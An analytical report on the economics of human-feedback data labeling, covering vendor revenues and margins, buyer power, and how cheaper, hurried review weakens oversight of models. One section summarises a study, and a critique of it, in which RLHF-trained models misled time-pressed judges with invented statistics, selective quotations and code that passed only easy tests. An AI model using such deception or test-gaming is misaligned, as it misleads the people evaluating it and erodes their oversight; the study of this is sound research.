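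Workers also blame poor instructions. One fact checker, who had seen instructions revised three or four times in quick succession on some projects, guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. Workers have a reason to blame instructions rather than themselves, but frequent revisions would make labels inconsistent even if everyone followed the current version perfectly.

Short projects and high turnover could have a similar effect because people need practice. Suppose a labeler makes more mistakes during the first five hours on a project. Those hours are 31% of the work on a project canceled after two eight-hour days, but only about 4% on one with 116 paid hours. Survey respondents had been with their current employer for a median of one year, but they could have changed projects many times in that time, and each change would bring another five hours of learning.

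Strict conditions may also improve labels. Monitoring can catch people who sell their accounts or let a chatbot do the work, and removing careless labelers raises average quality. But the same pressure can also lead labelers to cheat. In Dzieza's article, a retail expert whose time limit kept shrinking turned off the monitoring software, Insightful, and asked chatbots for help.

The quantitative evidence doesn't settle whether working conditions affect the accuracy of labels. The slower judgments in *JudgmentBench* were somewhat more accurate, but the lawyers chose their own pace, and the faster ones may have differed in other ways. A UCLA Anderson Review article about a survey of more than 900 Mechanical Turk workers raises the possibility that mistreating workers harms the resulting algorithms. The survey covered workers' views of their situation, so it can't show how accurate their labels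 were.

A vendor could test the effect of time pressure by giving randomly chosen labelers twice as long and comparing both groups on the planted items that many projects already include. Job insecurity would be harder to test because the vendor would have to guarantee some labelers several months of work. It could then compare their error rates with those of labelers on ordinary contracts. A vendor that found large effects would have to choose between raising its costs and selling labels it knew were worse, so vendors have little reason to run these tests or publish the results.

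## Who sells human feedback, who buys it, and where does the money go?

How freely a vendor can give labelers more time or steadier work depends on how much of each sale it keeps and how easily its customers could leave. The three vendors with the largest reported revenues, Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, are all based in San Francisco and have competed for the same few developers.

Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, had worked at Google, Twitter and Facebook, where he found the labels he got from vendors full of mistakes. *Feeding the machine* reports that Chen thought of those vendors as "body shops" that tried to make up for poor quality with more people. Surge recruited more selectively and overtook Scale without raising outside money, according to Palazzolo and Weinberg's *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI*. An encyclopedia entry, *Surge AI*, lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft,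 Meta and Anthropic as customers and gives the company 110 employees in 2025, not counting labelers.

Other vendors built their labeling businesses on networks they already had. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* describes how Handshake recruits labelers through its job site for students and graduates, and how Turing draws on its older business of supplying technical staff. Prolific began by finding participants for academic studies. Reliable revenue figures for these three are scarce.

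Better figures exist for the big three. The Information saw Mercor's financial documents in July 2026, and Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, has estimated Mercor's more recent sales. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (Huang and Wang, 2026), a long Chinese report on data vendors, takes Surge's revenue from a *Forbes* interview in which Chen said the company had been profitable almost from its first day. Outlook Business has an estimate for Scale.

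| Vendor | Revenue | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 | The Information |
| Mercor | $3 billion | Annualized, end of October 2026 | Sacra |
| Surge AI | about $1.2 billion | 2024 | Huang and Wang |
| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 | Outlook Business |

Annualized revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so it makes a fast-growing company look larger than it does in its accounts. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said the company's annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). On that basis, June would have brought in about $167 million, or 27% of revenue for the first half of the year.

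### Following a dollar through Mercor

The $614 million is gross revenue, which counts everything customers pay, including what Mercor passes on to labelers. It is 70% more than Mercor's gross revenue for all of 2025, which was therefore about $361 million.

*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same documents, reports that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and it expects 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. The summary wrongly describes the 70% figure as growth over the first half of 2025, but its revenue and customer figures match The Information's.

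Mercor said in October 2025 that it paid contractors $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year. With a 27% margin, that implies revenue of about $750 million a year, close to the $760 million annualized rate that Sacra estimates for the end of 2025.

When a developer paid Mercor a dollar in the spring of 2026, about 67 cents went to labelers. An American contractor would owe roughly 9 of those cents in self-employment tax, before any income tax. Mercor kept the other 33 cents to cover staff, recruitment, offices and software, and anything left over was profit. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries. Some of the money developers pay for human judgment may therefore return to them as payment for using their models.

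The next table shows what Mercor's margins imply for an hour of work that pays the labeler $110, the company's reported average in October. It treats all direct costs as pay.

| | 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | 2027 forecast | 2030 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers' share of a dollar | 73¢ | 67¢ | 54¢ | 44¢ |
| Mercor's share of a dollar | 27¢ | 33¢ | 46¢ | 56¢ |
| Price of an hour that pays $110 | $151 | $164 | $204 | $250 |

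Developers would presumably resist paying $250 for the same hour. If the price stayed at $164, a 56% margin would leave the labeler with $72. But Mercor can also raise its margin by selling the same work more than once. Chirag Mahapatra, a Mercor vice president, told Huang and Wang that some datasets belong to one lab while others can be sold to several customers.

Suppose a dataset costs $67 in labor and sells to one developer for $100, which gives the seller a 33% margin. If two developers each pay $75 instead, revenue is $150 and the margin is 55%. Each developer pays a quarter less and the labelers earn the same amount, although their share of the revenue drops from 67% to 45%. But the developers give up exclusivity, and one that hopes to beat its rivals at legal work may not want them to train on the same data.

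Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, when it announced a $750 million funding round. That is ten times its annualized revenue in June and about 30 times its annualized gross profit at a 33% margin. Employees also sold shares in the round, and Riley notes that Mercor hasn't disclosed how much of the $750 million went to them rather than to the company.

### A few buyers and many sellers

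In the first half of 2026, Mercor earned roughly $559 million, about 91% of its revenue, from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, September 2025) put each leading lab's spending on data annotation at roughly $1 billion a year.

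A customer that large can bargain hard. Suppose a developer provides 30% of a vendor's revenue and demands a discount. For every $100 of work, the vendor pays labelers $67. Because labelers are contractors, the vendor would stop paying that $67 if the developer left, but it would still owe rent and salaries. Any price above $67 is therefore better for the vendor than losing the order, at least until it can cut those other costs. Rival vendors are in the same position, so if several bid for one big order, they could push the price close to the cost of labor.

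Mercor's margin has instead risen while its revenue multiplied, perhaps because developers can't easily switch vendors at short notice. Huang and Wang report that orders tend to arrive suddenly, that good experts have become hard to find, and that Mercor's staff sometimes live at the customer's location while building a network in a new field. A developer that needs several hundred tax lawyers next week will pay for speed. Total spending has also grown so quickly that vendors have had less reason to undercut each other.

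That could change if spending slowed. Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* notes that customers of labeling companies have cut back from time to time. A vendor that has to lower its prices can protect its margin by paying labelers less.

The Information says Mercor's business could suffer if OpenAI, Anthropic or another big customer switches to a rival. Mercor has told investors that by 2028 it will earn more from AI startups and large companies in other industries than from foundation-model makers, and that the model makers' share of revenue will fall below a third by 2030. Its fundraising material lists Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi as customers.

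This forecast is ambitious. If model makers accounted for 91% of the $2 billion annual rate in June, other customers were spending about $180 million a year. Even if model makers' spending did not grow, other customers would have to spend about 20 times as much to bring the model makers' share down to a third.

### When a customer leaves

In June 2025 Meta paid $14 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new superintelligence lab. Other developers had been giving Scale unreleased model outputs, safety data, rubrics and product plans, and now a competitor owned almost half of the company. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) describes the confusion among employees.

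Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 before it pulled back, according to Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*. That is nearly a quarter of Scale's estimated 2024 revenue. OpenAI also phased out its work with Scale. When Scale cut 14% of its staff in July, its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, told employees that it had expanded too quickly and become too bureaucratic, but he also mentioned "shifts in market demand" (OODA Loop).

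Scale's managers have disputed that the company depends on Meta. In September 2025, Droege told Axios that each of Scale's main lines of business brought in several hundred million dollars (*Scale AI's Jason Droege*, 2025). Scale had just announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $100 million. Its chief financial officer told CNBC (2025) that the company was "not captive to Meta" and still did business with all its customers. But Scale's website named Meta as a client and no longer listed OpenAI, Google or xAI.

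Meta agreed to buy from Scale as well as invest in it, which may have limited the damage. Simplify's *Scale AI*, a company profile on a job site, cites a *Forbes* estimate that Meta's yearly purchase commitment, which runs through 2030, equals nearly half of Scale's sales. According to the same profile, the Pentagon raised its spending cap with Scale to $500 million in May 2026, though it may spend less.

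Meta suspended its work with Mercor for a different reason, a data breach. In late March 2026, attackers got into Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, open-source software that companies use to connect to AI models. The breach may have exposed up to four terabytes of data, including contractors' personal details, and led to class-action lawsuits. Meta had not resumed the work by late July.

*Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) treats Mercor's loss of Meta as a customer as a warning to investors, but Mercor's annualized revenue in June was more than two and a half times its December level. Revenue might have grown faster if Meta had stayed.

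Developers seem to have tolerated a security breach more readily than a change of owner. A vendor can fix its security, but Google couldn't do anything about Meta's stake in Scale. Some developers had also just left Scale, so they had one fewer large vendor to turn to.

Nvidia, which trains open models called Nemotron, is a Mercor customer and now also an investor. It was already spending more with Mercor when the two companies discussed the investment in August, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达据悉正与其AI数据供应商Mercor商讨融资事宜*. Nvidia is one of 13 investors that Foody names, so it probably has far less influence over Mercor than Meta has over Scale.

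### Paying before the quality is known

Checking an expert's label takes another expert, so a developer often has to pay before it knows what it has bought.

When developers can't tell careful labels from careless ones, careful vendors can be driven out of the market. Suppose careful labels cost $100 to produce and are worth $150 to a developer, while careless ones cost $50 and are worth $60. If half the vendors are careless, a purchase is worth $105 on average. At that price, a careful vendor makes $5 per sale and a careless one makes $55. If 60% of vendors are careless, the average value falls to $96, and careful vendors lose money on every sale.

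Developers can start with a trial batch, but a small trial gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If experts recheck 50 items and find five wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. The vendor can also put its best people on the trial and use others for the main order.

A more direct check is a trial training run, which researchers call an ablation. The developer trains two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one gets the new data, and compares their scores. This shows whether the data helps, but the developer must pay for the computing, and the effect of a small dataset may be too small to distinguish from chance. The test used to score the models may also be faulty. OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, found serious faults in 59.4% of them, and has since stopped using the test.

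Huang and Wang report that Chinese developers have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy, run ablations, and blacklist vendors whose data is messy. They also relay unconfirmed accounts of vendors buying test questions to raise a model's scores, or paying experts to put their names to machine-made data. An ablation could fail to expose the use of purchased test questions, because they would raise the model's scores.

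A blacklist deters cheating only if future orders are worth more to the vendor than what it gains by cheating now. At a price of $105, a careful vendor needs 11 sales to earn what a careless one makes on a single sale, but at $130 it needs fewer than three. A developer that bargains the price down therefore weakens the blacklist, its best threat. But there are so few big buyers that a vendor that loses one loses a large part of its market.

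### From labels to simulated workplaces

Developers now order simulated workplaces, usually called environments. Each has a task, a set of simulated software, and a verifier, which is a program or rubric that scores the result. In an example from Huang and Wang, a manager asks an assistant to arrange a trip to Shanghai next week to see someone. The model has to search messages and calendars to find out who the manager means and when both are free, then make the bookings.

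The vendor has to build email, calendar and booking systems that respond when the model sends a message or changes a reservation. These systems must reset before each new attempt and keep each attempt's data separate, since thousands may run at once. Many vendors still deliver a fixed recording of one correct way to do the task, which is of little use if the model tries a different one. Experts still have to write rubrics for the parts of these tasks that a program can't check, and some rubrics have more than 100 criteria.

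Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly pay more than $1 million for a single environment, according to *The data industry is still immature*. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Foody had already invested his own money in Deeptune, which Dina flags as a possible conflict of interest.

Mercor has also reported that, after training on 1,928 of its tasks, a version of Alibaba's Qwen model solved 27.3% of a separate set of 480 tasks at the first attempt, up from 16.1%, a gain of about 54 tasks. A buyer would still want to test the effect on its own model.

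Vendors need realistic files to fill these simulated offices. Mercor has been offering failed or acquired startups up to several hundred thousand dollars for their code, emails, Slack messages and recorded meetings, according to Sina (2026). Humanlaya, a Chinese vendor, looks for bankrupt companies that had about 100 people at their peak. This money presumably goes to the companies or their creditors, not to the employees who wrote the messages.

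The prices Huang and Wang collected in China follow a similar pattern. A record of how someone used an application sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), so an order of 10,000 costs 10 to 30 million yuan. A complete record of a work process sells for around 10,000 yuan (nearly $1,500). These prices are quotes from industry insiders, so buyers may pay less.

A record priced at $150 to $440 costs about as much as the $375 expert verdict in the earlier worked case, but the labor to produce it can cost almost nothing. One seller tempted by these prices had founded an application whose users produced the records just by using it. As developers buy more software and more such records, a smaller share of their spending goes to labelers, even if expert pay does not fall.

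### Chinese vendors and American sales to China

China's own vendors are young and small compared with their valuations. UniPat, then less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating in September 2026 to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with Alibaba and Tencent taking part. Another competitor, Copula Lab, came out of the AI developer MiniMax and is preparing long finance tasks in Chinese. According to the headline of The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*, one vendor had just $30 million in orders, so its valuation was about 33 times its orders.

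Chinese AI developers differ in how much they buy from vendors. Huang and Wang found that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba bought more in 2026 and that DeepSeek has a dedicated data buyer, while Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, seldom buys from vendors. Some developers prefer to build environments themselves because they have found vendors' work poor. A vendor can't keep selling the same material to one customer, because the developer may turn 100,000 purchased items into 300,000 by varying them. The vendor then has to find a new branch of law or finance to cover.

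Chinese developers also buy from American vendors. The six largest reportedly spend about $500 million a year this way, a widely repeated figure that EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* traces to *Forbes*. *Forbes* got it from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The EconoTimes article also lists nine American vendors that the newsletter ChinaTalk linked to such work, including Mercor, Surge, Turing and Invisible.

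Figures for individual vendors account for only a small part of the $500 million. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Chinese labs supplied about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and paid AfterQuery at least $50 million a year. Mercor's sales to them were at most about $12 million for the quarter, or $50 million a year. The two vendors' sales total around $100 million, so the remaining vendors would have to sell about $400 million more for the estimate to be right.

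A Lawfare article argues that these sales should be barred because good data is scarce and American vendors shouldn't help Chinese developers catch up. Founders of Scale and micro1, which compete with Mercor and would benefit if it lost these customers, have also criticized it for selling to China. Foody has rejected the charge that this helps customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Куликова, *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*). Mercor still plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and seek more Chinese clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

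### Does labeling cost more than computing?

The best-known comparison of the two costs comes from Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They estimated that labeling cost about 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024:

revenue of the main vendors / computing cost of the final training runs ≈ 3.1

The numerator is the total estimated revenue of vendors such as Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. The denominator is the total reported computing cost of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large and Grok 2.

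Scale's and Surge's reported 2024 revenues total about $2.07 billion. If Zhu and Kang used those figures, the computing bill would be around $670 million, or a little over $110 million for each of the six models.

The two totals cover different things. Vendor revenue includes work for all customers, including armies and businesses that don't build large models, and work on models that developers abandoned or released later. The computing bill covers only the final run of each chosen model. Zhu and Kang say in footnotes that it excludes earlier research and data center construction. Developers run many experiments before a final run, and if these cost just 2.1 times as much as the final runs, total computing would equal labeling. The estimate also omits some labeling costs, such as smaller vendors and developers' own labelers, but these would have to be very large to offset the missing computing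 costs.

Zhu and Kang also report that labeling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024. This can't describe the whole industry, because $2.07 billion divided by 88 is about $24 million, far too little for a year in which Scale was already a major supplier. Zhu and Kang attribute most of the increase to Mercor, whose annualized revenue they say grew from $1 million to $100 million. But Sacra puts Mercor at $34.6 million at the end of 2024, so it probably didn't reach $100 million until the following year.

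Zhu and Kang assume a price of $100 per example in their two case studies. MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 examples and $500,000 of computing in its reinforcement learning stage, so the examples would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computing. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, 600 examples would cost $60,000, against $360 for computing. Zhu and Kang point out that labeling would still cost more than computing even at $10 per example. The break-even price is $3.57 per example for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL.

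But neither team is known to have paid such a price, and developers can get many examples from public collections or generate them with other models. Both projects also started from models that had already gone through expensive training, and the computing figures leave out that cost. The cases make it plausible that expert data can cost more than the last stage of training, but they don't show that developers spend more on people than on computers overall.

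Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, get much higher ratios because they estimate a different cost, that of paying people to write from scratch all the text used to train 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at very low wages, the writing would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

The ratios are so high because models train on so much text. If a model learns from 10 trillion words, and people paid $2 an hour write 1,000 words an hour, the text takes 10 billion hours to write and costs $20 billion. That would be 200 times the cost of a $100 million training run. Kandpal and Raffel use their estimate to argue that developers owe something to the people who wrote the books, articles and code in their training data. The estimate doesn't measure actual spending, since developers seldom paid those writers, and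 almost none of the work it covers is human feedback.

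## What happens to the quality of oversight when the budget is tight?

The verdict priced earlier costs $375 because three experts each spend half an hour on it. A developer that can't afford this can reduce the cost in several ways, but each lets a different kind of error go uncaught.

| Way to save | New price of the verdict | Errors that become more common |
|---|---|---|
| One expert instead of three | $125 | One person's slips and misreadings |
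| Half the time | $187.50 | Omissions, and mistakes that depend on distant parts of the text |
| Generalists at $20 an hour | $60 | Mistakes that look right to anyone outside the profession |
| No review | $312.50 | Careless or dishonest work |
| Half as many items | $375 | Rare failures that never reach a labeler |

Developers can also use AI labels or show labelers a model's suggestions, but those savings bring problems of their own.

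### What a majority vote can fix

If each of three judges is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, then

P(majority is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* matched the intended order in about two-thirds of their comparisons. If each judge is independently right 67% of the time, a majority vote is right 75% of the time with three judges and about 80% with five. Going from five judges to one therefore cuts a developer's labor bill by 80% but raises its error rate from about 20% to 33%.

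Three experts who are each right 85% of the time reach 94% by majority vote, so dropping two of them raises the error rate from 6% to 15%. The developer can keep the 94% by hiring the third expert only when the first two disagree, since a third vote can't overturn two that agree. The first two will disagree on about a quarter of items, so the average item needs 2.26 judgments instead of three, and its price falls from $375 to $282. The physicians who built the *ProMedical* test used much the same method.

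Generalists have a lower hourly rate than experts, but getting the same accuracy from them can cost more. If five generalists are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right only 68% of the time. Paying each of them for half an hour at $20 an hour costs $50, while half an hour from one expert who is right 85% of the time costs $62.50. Matching the expert's accuracy would take 27 generalists and cost $270.

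Even these modest gains depend on the lawyers making independent mistakes. Suppose each lawyer is right 75% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs, but only 35% of the time on the remaining fifth, which contain a trap such as a polished summary that omits a clause. Each lawyer's average is still 67%, but a majority vote now reaches only 73% with three lawyers and 76% with five. Adding more lawyers can't raise accuracy past 80%, because a larger panel is more likely to choose wrongly on the pairs that contain a trap. If all the lawyers are wrong on the same pairs, voting adds nothing.

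Generalists probably share more of their mistakes than experts do, because they have the same gaps in their knowledge. If five generalists review a summary that treats a certain clause as binding, and none of them knows that a state's law voids it, all five will approve the summary.

### More judges or more items

For training data, money is often better spent on more items than on more judges per item. The training value of a noisy two-way label is roughly proportional to (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that the label is correct. This is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect label. A single judgment that is right 67% of the time scores 0.116, so three pairs with one judgment each score 0.347 in total, while a majority vote of three judgments on one pair scores 0.240. This advantage holds only when the judges' mistakes are random.

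Test data needs more accurate labels than training data, because a wrong label can make a good answer count as a failure. It also needs enough items to give a precise result. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about five percentage points, and with 100 it is about ten. Rare failures may not appear in a small test. If one contract in a hundred has an unusual clause that the model misreads, a test of 100 randomly chosen contracts has a 37% chance of including none of them. With 300 contracts, the chance falls to 5%.

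### Judges with three minutes

Cutting the time per judgment can do more harm than adding random errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people under time pressure judged a model's work before and after the model was trained on human feedback. The models were small and are long out of date, but the study remains one of the most direct tests of the effect on human judges.

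In the reading task, 35 people hired through Upwork saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or around 15 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

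| | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on general chat ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, with a reward model trained for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Judges approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more correct. Reduced effort doesn't explain this, since readers used the full three minutes in both cases and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. A few gullible judges can't explain it either, because between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the task, did worse after the models were trained.

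More votes would not have solved the problem. At an error rate of 58.5%, a judge is right 41.5% of the time. If that held for every question, a majority vote would be right 37% of the time with three judges and 34% with five.

The trained models had become better at passing the checks people used. In the reading task, they backed wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations, and their arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The students typically checked a program with a few simple tests. To imitate this, Wen and colleagues had rewarded the models in training for programs that passed the two easiest tests available. The resulting programs often passed the students' tests but failed harder ones, and were more difficult to read.

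### Did the experiment exaggerate the effect?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious faults in the training setup. The code had cut the passages to about 480 tokens, a tenth of their average length. When they checked with GPT-4o, it found that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the shortened passages. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The language model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so the easiest way to score higher was to sound convincing.

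Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the two reading setups with the full passages and a newer Llama model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues argued that withholding the passage from the reward model fairly imitates people who have no time to check a long reference. They also argued that companies with less computing power than the leading labs often have to cut long texts.

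The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It weakens the results about the judges less, since Chandna and colleagues didn't try to repeat them. People who had the whole passage but only three minutes to use it still approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers. The critique may also weaken the programming result less. The code cut off about a third of the programming prompts, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

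The corrected run is encouraging because the model learned to answer correctly when both it and the reward model were given the whole text. But the run restored the text to both at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from better checking.

### Why hurried checks matter most for long tasks

A lawyer with half an hour can read only a quarter of a 30,000-word contract. If that quarter is chosen at random, the lawyer has a 75% chance of missing an important clause and so not penalizing a summary that omits it. On average, the model then gets only a quarter of the reward it should for covering the whole contract accurately, but the full reward for writing clearly and confidently. Training repeats this imbalance over thousands of examples.

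Lawyers in a hurry first read the contract clauses that usually matter, such as liability and termination, so they catch common omissions and miss unusual ones. A model trained on their feedback would learn to cover the usual clauses well but would get little correction on the rest. This is less of a problem with a half-page answer, which even a hurried reviewer can look at in full.

### What different kinds of pay reward

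Suppose an expert can judge a summary carefully in 30 minutes or glance at it in 10. At $62.50 per item, careful work earns $125 an hour and glancing earns $375. Hourly pay removes this temptation, but the labeler then earns more by taking longer, which is one reason vendors add time limits and monitoring. Neither kind of pay rewards accuracy unless somebody checks it. Careful work is worth the labeler's while only if

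S ≤ a · d · L

S is the value of the time a labeler saves by glancing at an item instead of reviewing it carefully, a is the share of items that get checked, d is how much glancing adds to the chance of failing a check, and L is what the labeler loses by failing. Here a glance saves 20 minutes, worth about $42 at $125 an hour. If 40% of hasty verdicts and 15% of careful ones are wrong, d is 25 percentage points.

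| Share of items checked | Loss needed to make careful work pay |
|---|---|
| 100% | $167 |
| 20% | $833 |
| 5% | $3,333 |

A developer that cuts checks from 20% of items to 5% must therefore make the penalty for failing a check four times as large. In practice, labelers mostly stand to lose future work, which is worth little on a project that may end tomorrow. Large penalties would also punish careful labelers. If 5% of items are checked and 15% of careful verdicts are wrong, a careful labeler who judges 100 items has a 53% chance of losing $3,333 at least once.

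The checks also have to cover what the developer cares about. If reviewers read only the written explanation of a verdict, labelers have a reason to improve their explanations and spend less time on the contract.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep human checkers alert rises sharply as models improve and errors become rarer. The formula above gives a similar result. If 10% of summaries contain a serious error, a labeler who approves everything unread is wrong 10% of the time. A careful labeler who catches nine errors in ten, and raises no false alarms, is wrong 1% of the time, so the difference, d, is nine percentage points. If only 1% of summaries contain an error, d falls to 0.9 points. Even if somebody checks every item, the loss needed to deter the same $42 shortcut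 then rises from $463 to $4,630.

### Do higher pay and bonuses improve accuracy?

Extra pay improves work on some tasks but not others. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They paid 1,000 workers a base of 50 cents to proofread short articles containing 20 planted spelling mistakes. Some workers could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, while others received the extra dollar regardless of performance.

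Both groups found about 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers who got only the base payment. The conditional bonus cost less, with total pay of 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50. In a follow-up, neither a five-cent bonus nor a bonus that required finding every mistake had much effect.

Some workers learned that finding a single mistake would guarantee their base payment. Among them, those with no bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers without the guarantee, probably because they no longer feared rejection. A developer that accepts all submitted work may lose accuracy for the same reason.

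Bonuses made no clear difference when workers transcribed handwriting or heavily accented speech. The handwriting was easy, and average accuracy was already 95%. For the speech, accuracy was only 75%, but people who spent longer did no better, so they were probably limited by what they could make out. Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot at fixed pay and comparing the time people take with the quality of their work. If extra time doesn't improve the work, a bonus probably won't either.

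Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, compared a bonus with better instructions. They asked 307 people whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were accessible to wheelchair users. Some people got a vague standard, and others got precise rules about steps, curbs and handrails. Half could earn an extra £3 by getting at least eight of ten randomly chosen photographs right.

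| | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Extra time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 78.2% | 80.1% | 27% |
| Precise rules instead of a vague standard | 74.9% | 85.6% | 15% |

The bonus may have been weak partly because ten photographs are a poor test of accuracy. Someone who is right 78.2% of the time has a 62% chance of passing, and at 80.1% the chance is only 68%. The advantage of the rules is probably overstated, because the researchers used the same rules to decide which answers were correct. A labeler who knew only that an entrance must be usable without help could reasonably accept a ramp without a handrail, and the researchers would have marked that answer wrong. Still, a developer that has a definite standard should tell its labelers what it is, which costs less than paying each of them a bonus.

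Bonuses may improve judgments of long summaries because, as in proofreading, more reading turns up more omissions. They won't help a generalist recognize a legal error, just as they didn't help people understand an unfamiliar accent, and they can't make up for a deadline that is too short. Readers in the study by Wen and colleagues earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one, and were still wrong more than 40% of the time. None of these experiments tested professionals on long documents, so the effect of bonuses on expert labels is largely a guess.

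### Hidden test items

To pay labelers for accuracy, a developer has to measure it, usually by planting items whose answers it already knows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a labeler who earns a bonus for passing such a test. In the model, adding test items helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest, because a more precise test lets the labeler safely reduce their effort until they are only just good enough to pass.

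When labelers adjust their effort, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test items. Going from 25 items to 100 cuts it by a factor of about 2.4. If labelers never adjusted their effort, the variance would fall exponentially, and the same increase in items could cut a variance of 0.1 to 0.0001.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a good test item must have an answer that is certain and look like the rest of the work. In an experiment with 90 labelers, they compared realistic test items with obvious ones that told people which option to select. People who got every realistic item right did better on the remaining work than people who missed at least one, and the gap was smaller for the obvious items. So realistic items are better at identifying good labelers, though the experiment doesn't show that using them made anyone work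 harder.

Test items need certain answers, but they also need to resemble the real work. These requirements conflict for expert tasks, because a comparison has a certain answer when one output is plainly better, and developers hire experts to judge less clear cases. A lawyer could pass every test item and still guess on the difficult pairs. Liu and colleagues chose the pairs on which an existing reward model was most confident as their test items. If that model favors long answers, a labeler who always picks the longer one will tend to pass.

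Hidden items are also expensive when each takes half an hour. It takes about 30 of them to distinguish a labeler who gets 85% right from one who gets 60% right, with a 5% chance of error either way. That is 15 hours of work, or $1,875 per labeler at $125 an hour, plus the cost of establishing the right answers. On a project with 116 paid hours, the test would take 13% of the time. A developer can save money by reusing a few items, but labelers may learn to recognize them.

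A developer can't plant test items if its judges are the model's own users, who choose between two answers to their own questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users know their own questions best but have no obligation to choose carefully. To detect careless users, they propose generating the two answers with models of different strength. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer 70% of the time, a user who picks it only half the time is probably clicking at random.

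Spotting that user would take about 60 comparisons, again with a 5% chance of error either way. The method can also misclassify biased users as attentive. If the stronger model writes longer answers, someone who always picks the longer one will look like an excellent judge. A patient who asks whether two drugs are safe together knows the question well but often can't judge the answer.

### Scoring labelers against one another

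A developer that lacks correct answers can pay labelers for agreeing with each other, but they can agree without reading anything. Two lawyers who read carefully and are each right 67% of the time, with independent mistakes, agree on 56% of pairs of summaries, while two who always choose the longer summary agree on all of them.

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested more sophisticated ways of basing pay on other players' answers, using a repeated game. In theory, the payments made honest reporting one stable outcome. But players learned to coordinate on answers that carried no information, even in versions designed to make this unattractive. The payments made the reports worse, since most people were consistently honest when their pay didn't depend on others' answers.

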